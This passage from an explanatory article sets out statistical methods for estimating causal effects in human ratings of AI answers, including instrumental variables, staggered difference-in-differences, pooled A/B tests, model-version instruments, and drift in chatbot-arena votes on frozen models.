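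Length is simpler because the comparison includes everyone selected. Selection added 14 words, and dividing by 0.843 gives an effect of 16.6 words for receiving feedback. The exclusion restriction is very plausible here. A reviewer whose selected review drew no comments could not have known it was selected, so selection could hardly have changed what she wrote. A more realistic worry is that someone who got comments on one review also improved another in the control group, which would make the estimated effect too small.

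One could also divide by the effect of selection on revising, to find out how many words a revision adds. With 14.5 points as the first stage, the answer is

$$\frac{14}{0.145}\approx97\text{ words}$$

and with 13.0 points it is 108. This requires selection to affect length only by determining whether a reviewer revises. But 9.4% of reviewers would have revised anyway, and the comments may have led them to write longer revisions. If selection made these reviewers add 30 more words each, that would account for 2.8 of the 14 words. The remaining 11.2 words imply about 77 per extra revision instead of 97.

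The same calculation gives a stranger result for the authors' replies. Authors wrote 48 more words in response to selected reviews, on top of an average of 807 for controls. If this happened only because selection caused more revisions, each extra revision must have lengthened the reply by about 330 words. That seems too much for a revision of about 100 words. Selection probably had other effects too, such as better revisions by people who would have revised anyway, or more discussion by reviewers. (Their own replies to authors were also 6 words longer.)

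The comments hardly affected reviewers' scores. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed a score, compared with 7.5% of controls, and the average change in scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. A feedback company that added a similar assistant to its rating page might therefore improve raters' written reasons without changing their ratings much, although this assistant was not designed to question reviewers' scores.

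### When teams switch at different times

Companies often launch a page in one team or region first. Suppose a team in Lisbon gets the fact-search panel and its average rating falls from 3.8 to 3.5. Over the same weeks, the average in Manila, which doesn't have the panel yet, falls from 3.7 to 3.6 because the prompts have become harder. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts Manila's change from Lisbon's:

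$$(3.5-3.8)-(3.6-3.7)=-0.2$$

Lisbon may always have been more generous than Manila without biasing this estimate. What matters is that, without the panel, the two averages would have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call parallel trends. *How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (2026) writes it as

$$E[Y_{it}(0)]=\alpha_i+\beta_t$$

where $Y_{it}(0)$ is the outcome that unit $i$ (here a team) would have at time $t$ without the change, $\alpha_i$ is a fixed difference between units, and $\beta_t$ is a shift that affects all of them equally. The method also assumes no anticipation. If annotators in Manila hear about the panel and start checking facts before they get it, Manila is no longer a clean comparison.

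An analyst can check whether the two teams' ratings moved together before the launch. This check is useful but not conclusive, especially if the company chose Lisbon because its ratings had just jumped, since those ratings might have fallen back even without the launch.

To estimate the effect of checking, the analyst would calculate the same double difference for the checking rate and divide the double difference in ratings by it. If checking rose by 40 percentage points more in Lisbon than in Manila, the answer is again −0.2 / 0.4, or −0.5. This requires parallel trends for both checking and ratings, as well as the exclusion restriction.

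The usual regression can go badly wrong when every team eventually switches. Imagine that nothing but the panel affects ratings, and that its effect grows from −0.2 in the first month to −0.4 in the second as annotators learn to use it:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 3.8 | 3.6 (panel) | 3.4 (panel) |
| Manila | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 (panel) |

Between months 1 and 2, Lisbon falls by 0.2 and Manila doesn't change, which gives the correct estimate of −0.2. Between months 2 and 3, Manila gets the panel and falls by 0.2, but Lisbon also falls by 0.2 because the panel's effect there is still growing. Using Lisbon as the control group for Manila therefore gives an estimate of zero.

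The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the standard regression, with a term for each team, a term for each month and a single coefficient for the panel, estimates a weighted average of all such comparisons. Here it gives −0.1, although the panel lowered ratings by at least 0.2 wherever it was in use. If the effect had grown to −0.8 in Lisbon's second month, the regression would give +0.1, because a team already using the panel is a good control only if the panel's effect on it has stopped changing.

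Newer methods avoid these comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna group teams by when they switched and estimate each group's effect in each month, comparing it only with teams that haven't switched. Borusyak and colleagues fit the team and month terms to the untreated months alone, predict what each team's ratings would have been without the panel, and subtract those predictions from the actual ratings. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses this kind of imputation to study software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times.

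In the example, both methods find the effect of −0.2 in month 2, but neither can estimate anything for month 3, when every team has the panel. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) makes the same point about regions that have all adopted a policy. A company that wants to know whether the effect lasts has to keep at least one team on the old page. The analysis should usually leave out any team that had the new page before the records begin, as in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026), because there is no earlier period to compare it with.

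Even with a correct method and a million ratings, a rollout staggered across five teams may give an imprecise estimate, because a bad week in one office affects all of its ratings together. Randomly assigning individual annotators avoids this problem and doesn't require parallel trends, so staggering by team makes sense mainly when colleagues need to use the same interface.

### New guidelines on the same day

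Suppose that a company launches a new rating page, issues stricter guidelines and retrains all its annotators on the same day, and that ratings fall by 0.3 points. The page may account for 0.1 and the guidelines for 0.2, or the other way round. Collecting more ratings won't separate the two effects, and neither will random assignment if the same annotators get both changes. An analyst can compare the drop with normal day-to-day changes in ratings, but this only helps rule out an ordinary fluctuation.

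The examples used in training can shift annotators' standards. In preliminary results from Eckman and colleagues, workers who had started with less hateful tweets labelled 51% of a middle group of tweets as hate speech, compared with 33% of the same group for workers who had started with more hateful ones. If training examples work similarly, a session full of terrible answers could make annotators more generous for some time, even if the written guidelines had become stricter.

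The cleanest solution is to randomise the two changes separately. A quarter of the annotators get only the new page, a quarter only the new guidelines, a quarter both and a quarter neither. The company can also see whether the page has a different effect under the new guidelines. Many companies won't want this, because labels from two sets of guidelines are awkward to combine in one dataset. They could instead launch the page and the guidelines a few weeks apart, and reverse the order in some teams.

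If the launch has already happened, the details of the guidelines may help separate their effect from those of the page and the training session. Suppose the new rules concern only medical answers, and that ratings of medical answers fell by 0.3 while other ratings fell by 0.1. The extra drop of 0.2 is the effect of the new rules if the page and the training session affected both kinds of answer equally. This is the parallel-trends assumption again, applied to kinds of answer instead of teams. It would fail if the page included the fact-search panel, since medical answers probably contain more claims worth checking.

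A later rollback can also help isolate the new page's effect. If the company restores the old page for a random half of its annotators and keeps the guidelines for everyone, the two halves differ only in the page. However, habits learned on the new page may persist, so the comparison would probably understate the new page's original effect.

### Hundreds of small tests together

Large internet companies constantly run A/B tests, which show random groups of people slightly different pages. Most of the effects are tiny. In *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017) propose reusing old tests as instruments. A feedback company could collect a few hundred tests of its rating page, calculate the checking rate and average rating in each test group, and see whether groups that checked more gave lower ratings.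 If the groups are the same size, the slope of a line fitted to these averages is the 2SLS estimate. The company needs only the averages, not the individual ratings.

Pooling tests can also help with interventions that change several causes at once, which Peysakhovich and Eckles call "fat hand" interventions. A larger text box, for example, might make annotators write longer reasons and spend more time on each item. The company can't separate the effects of length and time with one test, but it can with many tests if they change the two in different proportions and it measures both.

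It would be natural to expect the estimate to improve as the company adds tests. It becomes more precise, but it doesn't converge on the right answer if the test groups stay the same size. In a simple linear case, their formula can be written as

$$\hat\beta_{\text{2SLS}}\to\beta+B\times\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n+\sigma_Z^2}$$

Here $B$ is the bias of a plain regression, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of checking between items, $n$ is the number of items in each test group, and $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the tests' true effects on checking. The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, so adding tests doesn't reduce the bias. The same bias affects 2SLS estimates based on annotator leniency. It arises because, with few items per group, the groups' checking rates differ mostly by chance.

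In the invented panel example, the plain gap between checked and unchecked items was −1.5 and the effect of checking was −0.5, so the bias $B$ is −1. Suppose annotators check 20% of items, which gives a variance of 0.16, and the tests' true effects on the checking rate have a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 1,000 items per group, the estimate approaches −1.1 as the number of tests grows, so 62% of the bias remains. With 10,000 items per group, it approaches −0.64.

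Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce the bias by discarding tests whose measured effect on the cause could easily be chance. This works best when most tests have almost no effect and a few have effects much larger than the noise. To set the threshold for discarding tests, they suggest splitting every test group in half and choosing the threshold at which the causes measured in one half best predict the outcomes in the other. Both halves saw the same page, but their chance differences are separate, so a relationship that holds across them is more likely to be due to the page.

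The researchers tested this method in simulations built on 798 test groups from Facebook. Ordinary 2SLS had over 70% less squared error than plain regression, and selecting tests more strictly reduced the error substantially further. The distribution of the tests' effects came from real data, but the researchers chose the true causal effects and the pattern of confounding. In some fully synthetic data, where a test's effect on one measure was unrelated to its effects on others, the stricter selection did little better than ordinary 2SLS.

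Researchers working with Netflix later found a way to keep the weak tests. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, estimate how much chance alone contributes to the relationship between the measured effects, and subtract it. If $\hat S$ and $\hat Y$ are a test's measured effects on the cause and on the outcome, the corrected slope is

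$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat S,\hat Y)-\omega_{SY}}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat S)-\omega_{SS}}$$

where $\omega_{SY}$ and $\omega_{SS}$ are the covariance and variance that would appear even if no test had any effect. The company can estimate them well because it has data on so many users. In 96 real comparisons at Netflix, the uncorrected slope was about 50% larger with one million users per test than with 15 million, so noise can matter even in enormous tests. The correction reduced the median bias by about 63%. That figure is less independent than it sounds, because the benchmark was the corrected estimate from the full data.

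Pooling also allows a weaker exclusion restriction. Tests may affect the outcome directly, as long as their direct effects are unrelated to their effects on the cause. Bibaut and colleagues show that the corrected slope still recovers the effect of the cause under that condition, although another standard estimator, limited information maximum likelihood, gives badly wrong estimates. The condition is doubtful for rating pages, since more intrusive designs probably have both larger effects on checking and larger direct effects on ratings. Suppose each page directly lowers ratings by 0.02 for every 10 percentage points by which it raises checking. The slope is then −0.7 instead of −0.5, however many tests the company has.

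A company that only wants to predict which pages will do well in the long run may not need to know the cause. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports a 2023 evaluation of 200 Netflix tests in which predictions from the first 14 days were 95% consistent with outcomes after 63 days. When the early predictions favoured launching a change, they were right 79% of the time. A feedback company could check whether a page's effect on annotator agreement in its first two weeks predicts its effect after two months.

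Choosing the page that performed best in a test creates a further bias. If a company tests ten designs that have no effect, the winner will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that this "winner's curse" persists however many past tests a company analyses. They avoid it by choosing the winner with one part of each test's data and measuring its performance with the rest. They applied this method to 123 past Netflix tests and estimated that a new rule for deciding what to launch would have increased the total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

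## Model version changes as instruments

A new model version changes the answers raters see. An arena may offer the old and new versions at the same time and draw one at random for each battle, or a company may replace the old version for everyone on one date. A random draw shows fairly directly whether raters prefer the new version. Using the version as an instrument for something narrower, such as length or tone, is much harder, because a new version almost never changes only one thing. A switch on one date has the same problem, and the ratings of the two versions also come from different times.

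### Longer answers that are also more correct

Suppose an arena randomly picks model A or model B to face the same opponents. B's answers are 200 words longer on average, and B wins 8 percentage points more often. An analyst who uses this random choice as an instrument for length divides 8 points by 200 words and concludes that every extra 100 words raises the win rate by 4 points. But B is also correct more often. If correctness accounts for 6 of the 8 points, length accounts for only 2, and the true effect is 1 point per 100 words.

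The exclusion restriction fails because B also wins votes by being more accurate. The error of 3 points is the direct effect of 6 divided by the first stage of 2. If B were wordier but less accurate, the same calculation could make it look as if voters dislike length.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, state the problem formally. They write for political scientists who randomly assign people to chatbots, for example a civil one and a rude one, but the argument applies equally to arenas. Let $Z$ be the assigned model, $D$ the feature of interest, $W$ all the other features that affect the outcome, and $Y$ the outcome. The assigned model determines both kinds of feature:

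$$Z\rightarrow(D,W)\rightarrow Y$$

The path through $W$ breaks the exclusion restriction when $Z$ serves as an instrument for $D$. The analyst can't avoid this by ignoring the draw and simply comparing long answers with short ones. If $Y(d,W)$ is the outcome when the feature has the value $d$, a comparison of texts with values $d$ and $d'$ is wrong by

$$\big(E[Y(d,W)\mid D{=}d]-E[Y(d,W)]\big)-\big(E[Y(d',W)\mid D{=}d']-E[Y(d',W)]\big)$$

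Each bracket shows how texts that happen to have a given length differ from texts in general in their other features. Both brackets are zero if length is unrelated to everything else readers care about, which is unlikely.

A conversation also depends on the person. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll talking to the rude chatbot. The therapist steers it towards civility and the troll trades insults with it, so they have very different conversations under the same assignment. Similarly, an arena voter who likes detail may ask for more of it before voting. Comparing everyone who got model A with everyone who got model B, whatever they did afterwards, avoids this problem because the models were assigned at random.

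Monotonicity is also doubtful. Suppose the models differ only in answer length, and B's answers are 250 words longer on 90% of prompts but 250 words shorter on the other 10%, which are simple factual questions. The average difference is still 200 words. Each extra 100 words raises the win rate by 1 point on ordinary prompts and lowers it by 3 points on factual ones. B then gains 2.5 points on ordinary prompts and 7.5 on factual ones, or 3 points overall. The estimate is therefore 1.5 points per 100 words, which is higher than the true effect on either kind of prompt.

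An arena has many models, so an analyst might use several of them to separate several features. Suppose correctness is the only other feature that matters, and B is correct 12 percentage points more often than A. A third model, C, writes 100 words more than A, is correct 2 points more often and wins 2 points more often. If $a$ is the effect of 100 words and $b$ the effect of one point of correctness, then

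$$2a+12b=8,\qquad a+2b=2$$

The solution is $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, which is correct. But if C is also friendlier than A, and this raises its lead from 2 points to 3, the same equations give $a=2.5$. Fresh and Shin warn that exclusion may fail unless the analyst has enough instruments for all the features the assignment changes. The analyst also has to measure all of them.

With a hundred models and length as the only measured feature, the estimate is roughly the slope of a line fitted to the models' average lengths and win rates. The slope is correct if the models' other merits are unrelated to the length of their responses. The French arena votes suggest that this kind of assumption fails for formatting, since the popular models there also tended to use more bold text.

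Even two versions that differ in a single stage of training can differ in unintended ways. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that training a model in a new response style also changed how often an automatic detector identified disclosures in its answers. Length was the obvious explanation, but the training had itself changed the length, so the researchers abandoned statistical adjustment for it. Instead, they told three versions of the model to aim for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared the answers by assigned target. Changing the target was enough to reproduce most of the gap, but this does not show that the style training had its effect through length.

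A feedback company could borrow this design, since a length instruction probably changes what an answer says much less than a different model would.

### How long the draw stays random

Even direct comparisons between models are reliable only within a period, because arenas keep changing each model's chance of appearing. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentions increased sampling for new and leading public models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, reports that the highest daily sampling rates in early 2025 ranged from 3.3% for Reka's models to 34% for Google's and OpenAI's. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that.

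Pooling votes from different periods can make equally good models appear to differ in quality. Suppose voters reject 15% of either model's answers in January and 25% in July. If the first model gets 80% of its votes in January and 20% in July, and the second gets the reverse, their rejection rates are 17% and 23%. The six-point gap comes entirely from when the votes were cast. Arena reweights its scores for unequal sampling, but reweighting doesn't correct for differences between January's and July's voters and prompts unless it also accounts for the date.

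The battles also change. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles in March 2026, and it has counted those votes since May. These battles have longer, harder prompts and more coding. Voters in them also favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its scoring regression. Comparisons should therefore stay within one kind of battle as well as one period.

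The analyst should also check that a model's name always refers to the same system. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the arena that differed from the one it had released. The arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The April 2026 policy let companies choose a system prompt for their models. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July onwards.

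### Reviews of successive app versions

When a company switches everyone to a new version on one date, there is no random assignment to use, and the natural approach is to compare ratings before and after. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, did this for Character.AI, an app in which people chat with invented characters. They collected 210,840 Google Play reviews from May 2023 to September 2025 and matched each one to the app version current at the time. They called a version a "shock" version if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. Average ratings rose and fell repeatedly, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Common phrases in the reviews included "hate new update" and "bring back old c.ai".

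The data can't show that the updates caused the changes, and Munira and Manikonda say that they can't fully isolate the effect of a version from other influences. They didn't follow individual users, so different people reviewed different versions. An update with a login bug may prompt reviews from angry users who would not otherwise have written one. If 100 ordinary reviewers give an average of 4 stars and 20 locked-out users give 1 star each, the average drops to 3.5, even though no ordinary reviewer has changed their mind.

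The app version is also a poor indicator of the model version. An update can change the advertisements, the login page or the content filter without changing the model, and the negative reviews mention all three as well as declining conversation quality. The company can also change the model on its servers without releasing a new app.

Some of the "shocks" may be due to chance. Munira and Manikonda chose the 0.3-star threshold because it was about the average change between versions, not because smaller changes were within the margin of error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and two versions have 50 reviews each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.3 stars. About a third of such comparisons would then count as shocks even if nothing had changed. Chance would also produce repeated rises and falls, because a version whose average is low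 by chance will usually be followed by one with a higher average.

With enough reviews from the same people, the company could account for chance and for changes in who writes reviews. It still would not know whether the product had become worse or its users had become harder to please.

### Judging models that never changed

The best evidence on that question comes from frozen models, which do not change after release. If ratings of a frozen model fall, the model can't be the reason. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* applies this idea to Chatbot Arena's public log for May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers kept dated versions that companies promise not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613, and models with published weights. They excluded 23 model names that could point to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

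A voter could choose the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The main regression asks whether the last option became more common for the same pair:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt}=\alpha_p+\beta\times\text{months}_t+e_{ipt}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ accounts for everything permanent about pair $p$, including how good its models are, so $\beta$ reflects only changes over time in the verdicts on the same two models. The share rises by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), compared with an average share of 17.1%. In 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, the rise was 1.91 points a month.

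Most model pairs appeared for only a few months, so the long trend comes from many pairs whose periods overlap. But fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

The ranking of the models was much more stable. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, and ties hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). Over those seven and a half months it could have moved by about 2 points either way, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in 2023, but the log has few votes and few models from that period.

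The stable ranking makes it unlikely that voters had become careless, since careless voters would choose the stronger model less often. But the prompts may have become harder. If people started asking questions that neither model could answer, they would reject both more often without changing their minds about which was better.

### Prompts, servers and page changes

The researchers therefore estimated the trend again for many subsets of the votes and with many adjustments. These are some of the results:

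| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for the prompt and conversation | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 | 0.16 |
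| Between the 11 major page changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Between all 56 page changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |

Adjusting for each prompt's language, length, and the difficulty and subject labels that a language model had assigned lowers the estimate only slightly. However, the log contains no prompt text, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical questions. They calculated that unrecorded features of prompts could explain the whole trend only if recorded and unrecorded features together explained 23% of the variation in votes, about twelve times what the recorded features explain alone. This assumes that the unrecorded features are as strongly linked to the date as the recorded ones. That seems like a lot, but the recorded features are crude.

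A model's answers can change even when its weights are fixed, because an operator can change the system prompt or the length limit. Of 40 frozen models that the researchers checked, only eight passed their strict test for stable answer length. Llama 3 70B's answers grew 5.9% longer each month, although its weights never changed. Different prompts may explain some of this growth. The trend was smaller among the eight stable models, which suggests that changes in the answers may account for part of the rise, but not most of it.

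The arena's operators changed the code of the voting page 56 times in this period, including 11 major changes that affected at least 50 lines each. If a new page had made voters harsher, the share of "both are bad" votes should have jumped when it appeared. The researchers estimated the jump at each major change and compared these jumps with those at 36 placebo dates without a major change. The average size was 1.6 points in both cases. The only two significant jumps at major changes were downwards, and all 11 add up to a fall of about 6 points, so redesigns are an unlikely cause of the rise. However, the analysis uses the dates when programmers saved the code, and visitors may have seen the new page on different dates. The trend between all 56 changes is also much smaller, which leaves the pace of the drift uncertain.

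### The same voters and the newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because sceptics replace early enthusiasts. To test this, the researchers followed 24,508 voters who appeared in the log over at least a month. The same voter's probability of rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 percentage points a month (standard error 0.13). When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points (standard error 0.68), based on 11,642 votes.

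Newcomers also became harsher. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" on a given pair rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival (standard error 0.13). If annotators resemble these voters, a company therefore can't restore its old standards just by hiring new annotators. In the same month, voters with at least ten earlier votes chose "both are bad" 2.56 points more often than those with fewer.

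A "voter" here is a network address. Several people in an office may share one, and one person may use several. If the people behind an address change, the comparison within voters is partly a comparison between people. An apparent newcomer may be an old user on a new connection. These errors make the two findings harder to tell apart, but they don't explain why verdicts on the same models became harsher overall.

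Another possible explanation is that voters judge answers against those in their previous battle. The arena chose the models for each battle, so the researchers could test this almost as if in an experiment. They found no sign that seeing a stronger model made voters more likely to reject both answers in the next battle. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 rating points stronger, voters were 0.11 percentage points less likely to do so (standard error 0.09). Comparing only votes by the same person gives a drop of 0.25 percentage points (standard error 0.09). The test leaves out voters who didn't return for another battle, some of whom may have been put off by a weak model.

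The researchers think that people's standards rise gradually as AI improves. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on the site improved so much that an average model from the end would have scored about 78% against an average one from the start. But the share of "both are bad" votes across all models barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last. This fits the explanation, but the models' average quality rose almost linearly over time, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. They also can't tell from the votes whether people demanded more or had become better at noticing faults. Standards may rise at a quite different pace among paid annotators or today's users, because the voters had chosen to visit a site for comparing AI models and the log ends in August 2024.

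### What drift does to a before-and-after comparison

Suppose a company releases a new model version but keeps the old one running on a few requests. Raters reject 17% of the old version's answers in January. In July, they reject 27% of the old version's answers and 20% of the new version's. Changes in standards or prompts raised the old version's rejection rate by 10 points, and the new version's rate is 7 points lower than the old one's in July. This 7-point improvement is a difference-in-differences estimate with the frozen version as the control group. Comparing only the old version in January with the new one in July would make the new version look 3 points worse.

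A company that has already retired the old version could use other frozen models instead, if raters' standards change in the same way for all of them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested this on the 18 frozen models with the most data. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the study then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. The remaining rise would leave about one point of error in a six-month comparison.

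Shortening the comparison to two weeks has limited benefit. A drift of 1.71 points a month adds only 0.8 points in that time, but verdicts often jumped by more than that at the placebo dates for no known reason. Around the arrival of GPT-4o in May 2024, "both are bad" rose by 5.0 points on pairs of models that had not changed. A developer who had replaced its own model that week could easily have blamed the new version. Such arrivals did not always coincide with a rise. When GPT-4 Turbo arrived a month earlier, "both are bad" fell by 1.3 points.

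Drift causes an even larger error if the analyst uses the switch as an instrument. Suppose the new version raises the share of friendly answers from 30% to 50%, and friendliness has no effect on whether raters reject an answer. If the two sets of ratings are two months apart, drift adds about 3.4 points to the rejection rate. Dividing by 0.2, the increase in the share of friendly answers, gives the false result that making an answer friendly raises its chance of rejection by 17 points.

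Choices between two answers are safer. Since the ranking on the arena was stable in 2024, the company can test both versions against the same frozen opponent and compare their win rates. For the same reason, "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years are riskier to combine in a training set than choices between answers. The researchers suggest asking raters for both a label and a choice on every item. They also suggest having raters judge saved answers again at intervals, which holds both the prompts and the models fixed. But a company may not want to remove all of the drift. If users need more from an AI model than they did a year ago, their harsher ratings accurately measure how satisfied they are now.

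### Comparing users of the same version

Some companies won't keep an old version running for even a few users, because it costs money and gives those users a worse product. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes a method for this case. Tribbia, who works at Google, points out that a worldwide launch leaves no control group, and that marketing and press coverage arrive on the same day as the new model. But the model's quality differs between tasks, so people who mostly write code and people who mostly write stories experience different quality from the same version.

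The method gives each user $i$ a quality score that depends on the version $v$ in use at time $t$:

$$Q_{it}=\sum_c w_{ic}\,q_{c,v(t)}$$

Here $q_{c,v}$ is human raters' average score for version $v$ on task $c$, and $w_{ic}$ is the share of user $i$'s work that was task $c$ before the update. Economists call this a shift-share design because it combines changes common to everyone with each person's own shares. Tribbia subtracts the average for each version, which removes anything that affects all users of that version equally, and tests whether users with higher scores are more active. Fixing the shares in advance matters because people may move to tasks that the new model does better.

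Tribbia has tested the method only on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users, three versions and a known effect of 1.0. The method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect, depending on the statistical model. It recovered 62% when it used current instead of earlier task shares, and 63% without the adjustment for versions. The shortfall comes from imprecise measurement of the shares, and a standard correction for this raised the main estimate to 1.02. For the length of users' sessions, however, the same correction moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459, further from the true value of 0.400.

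The simulation can't show whether real users satisfy the main assumption, that coders' and writers' activity would have followed similar trends if quality had been the same for both. For example, software engineers might be using AI more each month because their employers encourage it. The method would then attribute part of that growth to better coding answers.

The method also depends less on the update than its description suggests. In the simulated data, the coding score rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing score from 2.79 to 3.77. If these were the only two tasks, the average score for someone who codes 80% of the time would rise from 3.36 to 4.28, and the average for someone who writes stories 80% of the time would rise from 2.93 to 3.90. The gap between them would be 0.43 before the updates and 0.38 afterwards, so most of what the method compares is a lasting difference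 between coders and writers. Tribbia notes that the method would still have variation to use if an update improved every task by the same amount. The method adjusts for subscription type and earlier activity, but any other lasting reason why coders are more active would look like an effect of quality. An alternative that used only changes within each user recovered 69% of the effect. Tribbia attributes the shortfall to fitting a straight line to an outcome capped at seven active days a week.

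One of Tribbia's checks could in principle expose such problems. It replaces the current version's quality scores with those of the next version, which can't affect what users do now. An apparent effect of future quality would suggest that something else about the users was responsible. The check showed a strong effect, but current and future quality had a 0.97 correlation in the simulated data, so it would have shown one even if the method worked. The check would be more informative for a real update that made the model better at some tasks and worse at others.

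A company could use the same method with ratings instead of activity as the outcome. It would then also have to watch for drift in the quality scores, since those come from human raters too. If raters become stricter about every task by the same amount, subtracting the version's average removes the change. But if they become stricter about code than about stories, coders will seem to have received a smaller improvement than they did.
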